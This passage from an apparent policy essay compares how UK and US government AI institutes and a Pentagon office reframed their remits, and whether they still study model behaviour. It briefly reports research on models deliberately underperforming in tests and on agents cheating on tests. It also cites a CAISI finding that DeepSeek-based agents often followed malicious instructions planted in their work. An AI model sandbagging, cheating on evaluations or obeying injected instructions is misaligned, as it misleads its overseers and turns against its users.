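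After the change, the institute did more work on model behaviour. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It also studied how to control models that might work against their users, and whether models deliberately underperform in tests. Later it measured how often agents cheat, and its directors wrote to Burnham about the unsolved problem of alignment. If the critics are right, a focus on security should have pushed these subjects out.

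The new remit may still have had a drawback. The government took bias out of the institute's focus, although bias can be a disposition of a system, as when it makes more errors about one group of people than another. Ministers presented the change as a matter of priorities. The later growth in alignment research cannot be credited to the new name, since models were becoming more capable and the institute already employed people who worked on these problems.

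In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to work on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in foreign AI.

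CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that September, shows how such a remit can include model behaviour. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. The models had learned to repeat these narratives, whether or not anyone intended it, whereas the first result involves an attacker exploiting a weakness.

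The evaluators were most ready to look for dispositions in models whose makers the government distrusted, a pattern also seen in Michael's complaint about Claude. Competition with China helps to explain which models CAISI examined first, but the centre later counted cases of cheating on agent tests, a behaviour common to models from every country, and warned other testers to check for it.

The Pentagon has also renamed its own AI office. The Chief Digital and AI Office, as the January memorandum calls it, is now the Super Intelligence Office. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, so the name fits poorly with the description of AI as a simple tool. It may help with recruitment or budgets, and it suits a department that wants to appear ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't show that the office now takes loss of control more seriously. Before the name changed, Hegseth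 gave the office the job of writing benchmarks for model objectivity, and the questions in those benchmarks are better evidence of which dispositions it looks for.
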